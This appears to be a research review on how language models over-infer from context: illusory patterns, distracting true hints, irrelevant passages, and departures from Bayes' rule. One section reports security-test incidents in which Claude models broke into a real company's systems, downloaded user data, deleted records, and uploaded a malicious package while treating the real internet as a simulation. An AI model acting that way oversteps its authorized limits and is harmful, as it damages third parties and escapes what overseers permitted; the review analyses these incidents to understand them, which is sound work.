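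The scoring is also a problem because it rewards a model for accepting a true claim even if the feed gives it no good reason to. A careful reader who withheld judgment on those 49 claims would lose marks. A proper test of a support check would score whether the feed supports a claim separately from whether the claim is true.

### Seeing patterns in lists and coincidences

In the rumor experiments, someone arranged the facts to suggest a link. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also find links in material that no one has arranged to mislead them (*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*). They gave three tasks adapted from psychology to nine models, with about 100 answers from each model, and to about 100 people per task.

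In the first task, participants read 39 statements about animals in two groups and chose which group a teammate should come from. The larger group had 18 good and 8 bad statements, and the smaller had 9 good and 4 bad, so the proportions were the same. In the second task, participants read 16 good and 8 bad reports about one company and 8 good and 4 bad reports about another, then chose which company's stock to buy.

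The third task described two coincidences. In one, an employee notices a sudden increase in emails between the boss and a coworker, and the next day learns there will be no promotion. In the other, the families of the owners of three construction companies stay at the same bed and breakfast, and all three companies later raise their prices. Participants rated how far the events might be connected, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal), with 4 labeled "uncertain".

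| Task | Neutral answer, according to the study | People | Average of the models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the smaller group of animals | 50% | 46% | 15% | 4% to 32% |
| Chose the smaller company | 50% | 40% | 31% | 6% to 66% |
| Rated the events as connected | 4 | 4.34 | 5.37 | 4.14 to 6.46 |

Mai and colleagues conclude that models tend to infer illusory patterns more strongly than people do. For the first two tasks, that conclusion depends on 50% being the right standard, and there is a good case that it isn't.

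Suppose an investor starts with no view about how often a company produces good news and treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This is called a uniform prior. After seeing some reports, the investor's expected rate of good news is:

(good reports + 1) / (all reports + 2)

The extra terms amount to having already seen one good and one bad report. This gives 17/26 = 0.654 for the larger company and 9/14 = 0.643 for the smaller one. For the animal groups, it gives 19/28 = 0.679 and 10/15 = 0.667. The larger option is slightly better in both tasks because the starting assumption has less influence when there are more reports. Its longer record also leaves less uncertainty, which a cautious investor would value. An investor who reasons this way should choose the larger company every time. A different prior could favor the smaller company, for instance if the investor expected most companies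 to have a much higher proportion of good news.

The comparison with people also has a problem, because one hundred people have different tastes and will divide over a close choice, while one hundred answers from the same model can all reflect one slight preference. A model that chooses the larger group 95% of the time therefore has not necessarily detected a stronger pattern than people who choose it 54% of the time. The instructions for the animal task told participants that there was no right or wrong answer.

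A control experiment with four of the models is better evidence of a bias toward larger groups. In this experiment, the larger option had a lower proportion of good reports. In the company task, 14 of 22 reports were good for the larger company and 8 of 12 for the smaller one. With a uniform prior, the expected rates are 0.625 and 0.643, so the smaller company is the better choice. Yet GPT-4o chose it only 35% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 41%. In seven of the eight combinations of model and task, models chose the smaller option significantly less than half the time. When both options had about the same number of reports, the models mostly preferred the one with the higher proportion, so they were able to use proportions.

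Even this control is not decisive. An investor whose starting assumptions were worth four good and four bad reports, instead of one of each, would rate the two companies equally, at 18/30 and 12/20. Stronger starting assumptions of the same kind would again favor the larger company. The models may well be counting good reports instead of weighing them, and their explanations often cited the greater number of positive statements. A clearer test would make the smaller option so much better that no reasonable starting assumptions could reverse the order.

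The coincidence task is closer to gap-filling, since it asks about an unstated cause or intent. The neutral answer is debatable here too. If three competitors meet and then all raise their prices, a reasonable person has some grounds for suspicion, so a rating above 4 is not plainly wrong.

A comparison that doesn't depend on the neutral point is more informative. Mai and colleagues wrote one version with evidence against the connection, where the decisions came before the emails and visits, and another with direct records of the connection, such as an agreement between the owners to raise prices.

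| Model | Evidence against a connection | Original coincidence | Direct records of a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.60 | 5.89 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 6.24 | 6.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.62 | 5.94 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.67 | 4.58 | 6.70 |

All four models responded to the strength of the evidence, but three of them rated a suggestive coincidence less than one point below documented proof. Whatever the correct rating for the coincidence is, documented proof should raise it by more than that.

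### Whether reasoning makes the error worse

The January paper by Hu and colleagues concludes that stronger reasoning makes models more likely to accept the rumors, though the evidence for this comes from small models. The conclusion is plausible because a model that does more reasoning to explain a set of facts may find more ways to connect them.

One test of step-by-step prompting covered two models with 7 billion parameters and a single event, Charlie Hebdo. Asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason before answering raised its acceptance rate from 67.8% to 70.9%. If this event contributed 35 distinct claims, as the percentages suggest, the increase amounts to five or six answers out of 175 and could easily be chance. The other model was a version of Qwen trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. Its acceptance rate rose to 81.7%, from 77.0% according to the January paper or 74.9% according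 to the November paper.

The other part compares models trained to reason with ordinary models of the same size. At 7 billion parameters, the reasoning model accepted 79.2% of the rumors and the ordinary Qwen model accepted 67.1%. At 14 billion, the rates were 76.8% and 71.9%. These differences are larger, but the extra training may have changed more than the models' reasoning.

The proprietary models showed the opposite trend. Acceptance fell from 85.5% for GPT-4.1-nano to 72.7% for GPT-4.1-mini and 65.9% for the full GPT-4.1. It also fell with each newer version of Claude Haiku, from 91.5% to 76.7% to 42.4%. The January paper acknowledges this and suggests that proprietary models have better safeguards. The newest model in the panel, Claude 4.5 Haiku, dates from October 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how later models would do.

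Mai and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning reduced the difference between models and people from 31 to 20 percentage points in the animal task and from 9 to 6 in the investment task. In the coincidence task, the models' average rating fell from about 24% to 11% above the human average. The November paper claims that asking for reasoning did not prevent the error in the two models tested. The evidence supports this claim, which is more modest than the January paper's.

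Telling a model what to reason about may help more than just asking it to reason. Mai and colleagues wrote a reminder for the coincidence task, asking models to outline other explanations and acknowledge uncertainty. They then identified the internal features that the reminder changed most and adjusted them directly, without the reminder. This lowered three small models' average ratings by 8% to 25%, but also reduced the quality of their answers by about 5%.

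### A real company taken for a practice target

Gap-filling can also lead a model to take harmful actions. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which, according to an earlier Anthropic report from July, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to retrieve hidden information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

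In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the names matched and it could reach the company's systems from the exercise network. Both facts were true, but the conclusion also required that whoever set up the exercise had permission to include any company that fit this description. Claude almost never questioned or tested its assumption, and it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

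The assumption seems to have affected what Claude did. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, Claude went ahead significantly less often. This suggests that the model cared about authorization to some extent and had concluded too readily that the attack was authorized.

This case differs from the rumor experiments because nobody had arranged the facts to mislead Claude, and because some of its context was false, since the prompt wrongly ruled out internet access. The prompt also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack, and Claude filled that gap itself. Anthropic attributes the behavior partly to recklessness, a willingness to pursue the task even when doing so could cause harm. Such willingness may make a model more likely to fill gaps with assumptions that let it finish the exercise.

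Another of the incidents shows how an established story can change how a model reads new facts. Claude Mythos 5 was on the real internet but kept describing it as a simulation, and it uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Anthropic later showed each system output from that session to separate copies of the model, without the preceding context, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized evidence that the system was real in only 1% of its actions. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the copies had to answer the question, while the original model could ignore it and did so 27% of the time. But in 72% of cases it explicitly described the output as part of the simulation.

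Belief explains less of Mythos 5's behavior here than it did of Opus 4.7's. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to say it was real, but had no clear effect on what it did next. In replays where Anthropic added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulation, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

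## True statements that do not bear on the question

In the last section, models drew false conclusions from relevant facts. They also change their answers after reading irrelevant text, such as a review of a charger's packaging when the question is which charger meets a list of specifications.

### On the subject, but not evidence

A statement can be about the subject of a question without being evidence for any answer to it. If its likelihood ratio is 1 for every answer, it should not change the reader's beliefs about the answer.

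*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the question is when Abraham Lincoln was born, and the passage states that his eldest son, Robert, was born on August 1, 1843. The passage gives a birth date from the right family, but a reader can infer from it only that Lincoln was born about a generation earlier.

Retrievers are good at finding passages like this because they rank text by similarity. Amiraz and colleagues gave models a question with one passage that did not answer it, and told them to decline if the answer was missing. They measured how distracting the passage was by the probability that the model answered anyway. Among passages without the answer, those the retriever ranked higher were more distracting. A second, more careful ranking step made the top few even more distracting, because it removed the obviously unrelated passages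 and kept related ones that lacked the answer.

As early as 2017, Jia and Liang showed that distracting sentences could make reading-comprehension systems fail. In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) found that adding one neutral sentence redirected 2% to 8% of correct decisions to a chosen wrong option, while adding text picked by an automated search redirected 61% to 73%. However, they did not check that the additions were true.

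### True hints and wrong answers

*TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Iran, written in Farsi and English from Wikipedia pages. Each question has four options, an explanation that supports the correct one, and a hint that is true but does not answer the question. For 956 questions, the hint points to a particular wrong option. Two annotators checked every item and replaced any hint that was too vague to mislead.

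One question asks whether the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife came from Switzerland, Germany, Austria or France. The explanation is that he married Josephine, a Swiss student, in 1914, so the answer is Switzerland. The hint is that he married a German student, Margaret Egert, in 1931. Both statements are true, but most of the models chose Germany when given only the hint.

Nine models answered the questions, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. These were their average results:

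| What the model saw | Correct, Farsi | Correct, English | Chose the hinted option, Farsi | Chose the hinted option, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.4% | 48.3% | 22.1% | 22.7% |
| Question and explanation | 96.8% | 96.8% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Question and hint | 24.7% | 22.8% | 65.7% | 67.1% |

Hints lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points (the paper's headline says 25%), so the models lost about half of their correct answers. About 87% of wrong answers matched the hint when the models saw it, compared with about 44% when they didn't. DeepSeek-V3 followed the hint most often, on 77% of the English questions. GPT-4o seems to have been least affected, but its published Farsi scores without a hint are identical to its English scores with one, probably because of a copying error.

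A rough calculation suggests that the hints changed some answers the models knew, not only their guesses. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the four options, it must know about 31% of the answers to score 48%. If the hints made every guess wrong but left known answers unchanged, accuracy would fall to 31%. It fell to between 23% and 25%, so on this assumption the hints also overturned at least about a fifth of the known answers. Real models also have partial knowledge, which is easier to overturn than firm knowledge.

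Some of the hints are also evidence. A question about Jamalzadeh's *first* wife suggests that he had at least two, and the hint names one of them without giving the order. Take a reader who knows nothing else, assumes two wives, and thinks it equally likely that Margaret was the first or the second. If she was the second, the first could have come from any of the four countries. The probability of Germany is then:

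0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625

Each of the other countries has a probability of 12.5%. Jamalzadeh was close to 40 in 1931, so an earlier marriage is quite likely. But even if the chance that Margaret was his first wife is only 20%, Germany has a probability of 40% and each of the others 20%. Germany is still the best choice for a reader forced to pick one. Being sure of it would be a mistake, but the test can't detect that mistake because it records only the choice.

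In other items, the hint is much weaker evidence. One question is when the University of Tehran's Institute of Journalism opened and which foreign university helped. According to the hint, Johns Hopkins helped the University of Tehran set up a doctoral program in cytopathology in 1343 of the Iranian calendar (about 1964). "1343, Johns Hopkins" is one of the options, but help with a program in the study of cells is almost no evidence of who helped found a school of journalism.

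Shafiei and colleagues report that the hardest cases are those where the hint partly overlaps with the correct explanation, for instance by sharing a person, an institution or a year, but they give no separate figures for these cases. The Jamalzadeh hint meets every condition in the question except "first", so a model has to notice the one condition it misses. Overlapping hints are also the most likely to provide some real evidence, which makes it harder to say how much of the effect is error.

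Believing a hint did not make models more likely to use it. When asked about the hints alone, models rated only between 45% (English) and 50% (Farsi) of them true. Adding a hint changed a model's answer about 38% of the time when the model had rated the hint true, and about half the time when it had been uncertain about the hint. A likely reason is that models recognize facts on familiar subjects, where they are also more confident in their answers.

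When models received the explanation and the hint together, Claude and GPT-4o still answered more than 98% of the questions correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B answered only 57% correctly in English and 62% in Farsi. When one of the statements answered the question, the stronger models could therefore tell which one it was. All nine models had to reply with just an option number, so the test does not show whether reasoning first would have helped.

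### Someone else's failures

TruthTrap has no condition with a true statement that favors none of the options, so it cannot separate the effect of a hint's content from the effect of added text. *Reading Too Much into Context*, by Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, comes closer to doing so. They tested what they call *passive exposure*, in which a passage appears before a task with no instruction to use it, and compared the answers with a no-context baseline.

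Their first experiment used 24 everyday decisions, each with a more cautious and a less cautious option. For example, an arts center with eighty sets of greeting cards to prepare can try a new folding method on ten sets first or use it on all eighty. Before the question, the model reads a technical insurer's digest of records from small manufacturers, repair depots and similar businesses. In one version of the digest, new procedures looked fine at first and then failed with repetition, while in the other they kept working. Neither version mentions greeting cards or the arts center.

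| Model | Less cautious choice with no passage | After reports of failure | After reports of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.8% | 0.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.7% | 6.7% | 78.7% |
| Five open-weight models, average | 42.7% | 28.6% | 64.2% |

The three commercial models moved further than the open-weight average, except that GPT-5.6 Sol moved less after reports of success. All three ran with reasoning switched off, which is not how people usually use them for decisions. Among the open-weight models, Gemma 4 E4B hardly reacted to reports of failure but became 19 points less cautious after reports of success.

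GPT-5.6 wrote the digests, and the insurer and its records are fictional, so the experiment tests how models handle text from another setting, whether or not it is true. Another experiment used real Reddit posts in which people explained their preferences, such as renting over buying. Replacing a post with one that took the opposite view changed the probability of a choice by 55.5 percentage points for housing, 39.9 for wind against nuclear power, and 27.8 for remote against office work.

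### Reviews of the wrong charger

In the product experiment, the shopper's requirements determine the correct answer. The shopper wants the cheapest charger that supplies at least 65 watts, has two USB ports and an Australian plug, and costs no more than 60 Australian dollars. Charger A costs $49 and supplies 65 watts. Charger B costs $44 but supplies only 60 watts, so A is correct. The model first reads three reviews of one of the chargers, about such things as its packaging, its labels and how polite customer service was.

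There were 24 such tasks, tested on the five open-weight models. With no reviews, they gave the wrong product an average probability of 9.1%. Reviews changed that probability as follows:

| Product reviewed | Praise | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one | +0.15 points | +2.40 points |
| The wrong one | +19.24 points | +17.10 points |

Which product was reviewed mattered much more than whether the reviews were favorable. Averaged across each row, reviews of the wrong product raised the probability that the model would choose it by 18.17 points, while reviews of the correct product raised that same probability by 1.28 points, a difference of 16.89. Replacing criticism with praise moved probability toward the reviewed product by only 2.19 points on average, so complaints about Charger B's box would have promoted the charger nearly as well as compliments.

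Models may favor whichever product the context has just named, but that alone would not explain why reviews of the correct product did not make models choose it more often, when its share could still have risen by 9 points. Extra text may also make models worse at applying the shopper's rule. This would add to the effect of naming when the reviews are of the wrong product and cancel it when they are of the correct one. Reviews of a third product that was not on offer would separate the two effects, but the experiment did not include any.

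Work on the internals of small models fits this two-part explanation. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put "Computers are useful" before the prompt "The capital of Germany is". This lowered the model's raw score for "Berlin" by 1.1, which cuts the odds of "Berlin" to a third if the scores of other words stay the same. They traced part of such losses to a few *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. With an irrelevant sentence in front, these heads promoted words from that sentence and, separately, drew less support for the right answer from the question. Blocking the added text from about ten heads per model recovered 57% of the lost accuracy. The five models tested had at most about 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may work differently.

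Some models are much more susceptible than others. Reviews of the wrong product moved Llama 3.3 70B by less than 4 points and Mistral Small by 26 to 30. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested models that grade whether text is safe and found that completely irrelevant information barely changed the performance of most of them.

### False claims about wind turbines

In the last experiment in *Reading Too Much into Context*, the five open-weight models had to accept or reject nine false claims about wind energy, for example that turbines do not work in the winter. Placing an invented passage about an activity outside wind energy before each claim raised average acceptance from 13.7% to 28.2%. The same passages barely changed acceptance of nine true claims about wind energy, which went from 88.6% to 88.8%.

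This looks like a particular susceptibility to false claims, although acceptance of the true claims was already 88.6% and had little room to rise. Comparing changes in log-odds is fairer. The odds of accepting a false claim rose by a factor of about 2.5. The same increase in odds would have raised acceptance of the true claims to about 95%, a gain of 6.4 points. The observed gain was 0.2 points (95% confidence interval −4.1 to +5.5). The lack of room therefore probably does not explain the whole difference, though this calculation is approximate because it uses averages.

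Another possible explanation is that the models reasoned by analogy from the passages, and did not simply become confused about the subject. One false claim is that the oil in wind-turbine gearboxes has to be changed every 500 hours. The passage printed as an example describes a sawmill conveyor whose gearbox needed "frequent complete replacement" of its lubricating fluid, and stresses that topping it up was not enough. It never mentions turbines, but it closely parallels the false claim. Its main point has no such parallel with the true counterpart, that geared turbines need lubricating oil. The explanation is plausible if the other passages resemble their claims as closely. Pairing each claim with a passage written for a different one would test it.

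### What reasoning and reminders changed

In a comparison on Qwen3-32B, reasoning before answering did not help the model disregard irrelevant passages. Reports of success made the model 31 points less cautious without reasoning and 55 points less cautious with it. Reports of failure also had a somewhat larger effect with reasoning, 30 points versus 24, but that difference could be due to chance.

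Zheng and colleagues read a non-random sample of 48 of the reasoning texts. In all 48, the model used the passage to support a choice, and in 25 it did so after acknowledging a limit to the passage. In one, the model noted that a report on proofreading showed a tendency and not a strict rule, then relied on it to recommend publishing after a single proofread. In another, the model asserted, with no basis in the prompt, that the arts center was "part of the same system" as the organizations in the passage.

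Other work suggests that the effect of reasoning depends on the model. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had an apple and an orange, included as many as five irrelevant mathematical statements, and asked how many fruits they had. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. OpenAI's o3 stayed more stable. The longer reasoning often returned to the irrelevant numbers after the simple answer had already come up.

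Reminders had mixed results. Zheng and colleagues added the sentence "When using external information, evaluate it critically" to the cautious-choice tasks. The five open-weight models then chose the less cautious option at these rates:

| | No passage | After reports of failure | After reports of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reminder | 42.7% | 28.6% | 64.2% |
| With the reminder | 34.2% | 25.4% | 57.1% |

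With the reminder, the effect of the failure reports shrank from 14.1 points to 8.9, a 37% reduction that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. But the reminder also made the models more cautious when they had no report to evaluate. The gap narrowed mostly because this lowered the baseline, not because the models read the reports more critically. The effect of the success reports grew slightly. On the Reddit tasks, asking models to remain objective reduced the difference between opposing posts by 15% to 20%.

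*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) also found that prompting helped little. Across three kinds of irrelevant context, prompting changed Qwen3-4B's average score by between −6% and +2%. Rewarding the model during training for finding the useful information in a noisy context raised the average by 17% to 55%.

Labeling the source does not reliably help either. When Zheng and colleagues presented the same passages as a tool result, four of the five models still moved in the expected directions. They propose, but have not tested, making the final decision in a fresh context that holds only the user's criteria and the relevant facts. This would be easy for the chargers, because the specifications settle the answer. In other cases, someone or something has to decide which facts are relevant, and that selection has its own risks.

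### When a shift is an error

For the chargers, any shift toward the wrong product is an error, because the shopper's rule and the specifications determine the answer. Reviews of the packaging change neither.

The wind claims are nearly as clear. A passage would need a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 to justify the average increase in acceptance. A sawmill's troublesome gearbox might be very slight evidence for frequent oil changes in turbines, but its likelihood ratio would be far below 2.5.

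The greeting card case is harder to judge. A report that new procedures often fail late in a run is at least weak evidence that a new folding method might do the same, and weak evidence can justify reversing a close decision. Suppose a trial on ten sets costs $5 in lost time, and an undetected fault would waste $50 worth of cards. The trial is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 10%, so someone who puts the chance at 9% should skip it. A report with a likelihood ratio of only 1.25 raises the chance to 11%, and the same person should now run the trial. Because a two-point change in belief can reverse a choice, a 50-point change in choices does not imply a 50-point change in belief.

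This defense has limits. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious option half the time without a passage and almost never after reading about failures. Weak evidence could justify that shift only if nearly all of its less cautious choices, across 24 tasks, were close calls. The digest also contains reasons to discount its evidence, including a statement that its records overrepresent insured losses. The experiment recorded only the models' choices. Asking them how likely a fault was, before and after reading the passage, would show whether their beliefs had moved too far.

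Researchers can also disagree about what is irrelevant. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) placed short personal stories before moral choices, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. It left out stories about events like a death in the family, because these could plausibly excuse someone from their usual duties. The remaining stories were milder, such as an encounter with a foul smell. Even so, negative stories lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the moral action by more than 30 points on average in clear-cut cases. Neutral and pleasant stories lowered it too, so part of that drop came from adding any story at all. Cases like this give the firmest evidence of error, because a bad smell earlier in the day is no reason to abandon an injured stranger.

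## How far models follow Bayes' rule

Irrelevant text should leave a belief where it was, and relevant evidence should move it by a definite amount. In log-odds, Bayes' rule gives that amount as a simple sum:

log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before the evidence + log likelihood ratio

Curated context can mislead a model that follows Bayes' rule only if the model starts from wrong beliefs or misjudges the strength of the evidence, for example by ignoring how someone chose it. A model that doesn't follow the rule could form false beliefs even from a fair sample. To test whether models follow it, researchers measure a model's belief before it sees the evidence (its prior) and afterward (its posterior), and compare the change with a likelihood ratio.

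### Where the numbers come from

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) calculates the prior, likelihood and posterior from token probabilities. Its dataset, generated with GPT-4o, has ten categories, each with at least five rival answers, 20 pieces of evidence and three conversation histories. For example, if the rival answers are "nurse" and "pilot" and the evidence is a remark about night shifts, the prior is the probability the model assigns to "nurse" before the remark, and the posterior is the probability it assigns to "nurse" afterward. The likelihood is the probability it assigns to the remark once the text has said that the speaker is a nurse. Each probability comes from a fresh copy of the model.

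This method takes every number from the model, so it tests whether the model's probabilities are coherent, not whether they are accurate. A model with very inaccurate beliefs about nurses could still pass. Other studies calculate the correct posterior independently of the model, for instance from the known behavior of a coin. They test the prior, the likelihood and the update rule together, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of them failed.

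Researchers can also ask a model to state its probabilities, but the replies may be unusable. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated psychology experiments with GPT-4o and Claude. In one, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite. A ratio is infinite when the model gives the evidence zero probability under one hypothesis. Bayes' rule then requires certainty whatever the prior was, so researchers can infer little from a confident posterior about how the model updates.

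### The right direction but the wrong size

Imran and colleagues define the *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* (BCC) as the correlation between the log likelihood ratios and the changes in log-odds that the models actually made. They calculated it over 6,460 comparisons per model. These are the smallest and largest models they list from three of the five families:

| Model and size in parameters | Updates in the right direction | BCC | Update gradient |
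|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion | 64% | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion | 68% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3, 1.2 billion | 74% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 75% | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3.1 billion | 74% | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14.8 billion | 76% | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Larger models were more coherent. Across all the models, the BCC had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

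A high correlation does not mean the updates are the right size. Suppose three pieces of evidence call for changes of 1, 2 and 3 in log-odds, and a model makes changes of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. The correlation is 1, but every update is 60% too small. The *update gradient*, the slope of a line fitted to the observed changes against the expected ones, reflects this difference in size. It should be 1, and it was below 1 for every model tested.

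The gradient depends on both the spread of a model's updates and how closely they follow the expected updates, since it equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. For the larger Llama model, a gradient of 0.46 and a correlation of 0.74 give a ratio of about 0.62. Its updates therefore had about 62% of the spread they should have had, and the rest of the shortfall comes from their following the expected updates only loosely. Errors in measuring the likelihoods would also lower the gradient, even for a model that updated perfectly. The gradient was lowest where the models found the evidence text least probable, so some of the apparent under-updating may come from the measurement. The study covers only models without chat training, none above 15 billion parameters.

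A larger chat model, Llama 3.1 70B, instead changed its beliefs too much when playing poker. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 of its statements of belief about an opponent's cards. The model's updates were three to six times too large and had almost no relation to the strength of the evidence (a correlation of about 0.06). It gave weak "trash" hands a probability of 17%, while the correct figure was 66%.

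*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the BCC to the beliefs models stated during games and to beliefs read from their internal activity. In early rounds, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones. The agreement weakened as the games went on.

### Coins, movies and science questions

Coin flips are a convenient test of Bayesian updating because the correct posterior is easy to calculate. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models sequences of flips from biased coins. Given enough flips, the models broadly followed the Bayesian posterior, and most of the remaining error came from biased priors rather than faulty updates. The flips also outweighed an explicit instruction about which way the coin was biased.

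*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found less agreement. The researchers gave seven models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the results of 100 coin flips one at a time. The coins landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. After 75 heads in 100 flips, a reader who started with a uniform prior should put the chance of heads on the next flip at about 75%. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50% and larger ones often went too far toward 0% or 100%.

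The models may overshoot because they are naming the likelier side, rather than because they hold a mistaken belief about the coin. The prompt asked them to "Predict the next flip", and the researchers took the probability of the answer "heads" as the model's estimate. Someone who must name one side of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time should say "heads" every time. A larger model that does this consistently would look overconfident. Asking for a percentage would help separate the two explanations.

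The same doubt applies to their movie task. Each model saw the average ratings that four types of user gave to various movies, with the titles hidden, and then 50 ratings from a new user. It had to identify the user's type and predict the rating of one more movie. The researchers measured how far each model's probabilities were from the Bayesian ones on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap).

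| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The largest models were better at inferring the type, but their rating predictions were further from the Bayesian ones. Some gap was inevitable because the Bayesian calculation used the full spread of each type's ratings, while the models saw only averages. That difference does not explain why the gap grew with model size, but the gap would have grown if the larger models put nearly all the probability on one best guess.

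Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, used written evidence instead of numbers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answered questions and stated their confidence from 0 to 1. On science questions, the averages were:

| Evidence in the context | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 67.0% | 0.925 | 73.0% |
| Correct explanation | 0.943 | 84.1% | 0.986 | 91.5% |
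| Explanation for another question | 0.714 | 53.0% | 0.861 | 70.0% |
| False explanation | 0.827 | 57.2% | 0.875 | 67.5% |
| Right answer from a guess or vague memory | 0.835 | 85.4% | 0.902 | 88.0% |

Good evidence raised the model's confidence, as it should. Irrelevant text lowered it, which Kim and colleagues count as a departure from Bayes' rule because such text should change nothing. However, they recorded the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, and the answer could change when text was added. In their illustration, a passage about flat tires leads the model to answer "tire" to a question about cells, with a confidence of 0.1. Bayes' rule relates two probabilities of the same claim, so comparing confidence in answers that may differ is not a reliable test of whether the model follows it.

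The results are more worrying for grade-school math problems, where false reasoning raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 0.740 to 0.931 while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%.

### Reasoning, and tests that need no likelihoods

Few of these experiments let the model reason. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models ran a series of experiments and updated their beliefs after each one. Without reasoning, models from several families and release years gave the true hypothesis a probability over 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program running its own experiments did. Their final success rates were also at least 30% lower than the program's. Reasoning narrowed the gap substantially for every model.

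Outside such artificial settings, the right likelihoods may be unknown. Researchers can then test for the *martingale property*, which holds when a reasoner cannot predict the direction of its next change of mind. A coherent reasoner that expected to become more confident tomorrow would already be more confident today. *From Drift to Coherence* had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly and found that their beliefs drifted at first, which violates the property.

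*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested whether reasoning models' earlier beliefs predicted their later updates. It also compared how much their beliefs moved with how much their uncertainty fell. A model whose beliefs move a lot while its uncertainty barely falls is overreacting. The models overreacted to the first batch of data, but their later updates were closer to the right size.

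### When breaking the rule helps

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of having models incorporate evidence. They measured how far each deviated from a Bayesian update, which they call the *information processing gap*. Some methods came close to Bayes' rule, while others seemed to use a learned shortcut. The shortcuts often led to better results on the task than exact Bayesian calculation did. The researchers conclude that the models' probabilities for how the world works are wrong.

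Suppose a model estimates that a symptom is 20 times more likely with a disease than without it, when the true ratio is 3. If the odds of disease were even before the symptom appeared, Bayes' rule gives a 95% probability of disease with the model's ratio and 75% with the true one. If the model uses a shortcut and answers 80%, its answer is inconsistent with its own estimate but much closer to the truth. A model can therefore score badly on coherence and still reach sensible conclusions.

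### Evidence with diminishing returns

If models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, a formula in which each further example counts for less than the one before may describe them better. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a formula.

Their main experiments used five personas, such as a narcissist or a believer that life has no meaning. The context contained up to 128 examples in which the question was whether the model would say a certain statement, and the answer fitted the persona. The researchers then measured the probability that the model would answer a new question as the persona would. Their formula for the log-odds of the persona after N examples is:

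log-odds = b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the prior log-odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α is a discount between 0 and 1. If α is 0, the total evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples, N, as Bayes' rule requires for independent examples of equal strength. If α is 0.3, 16 examples count for about as much as 7 undiscounted ones, and 128 count for about as much as 30.

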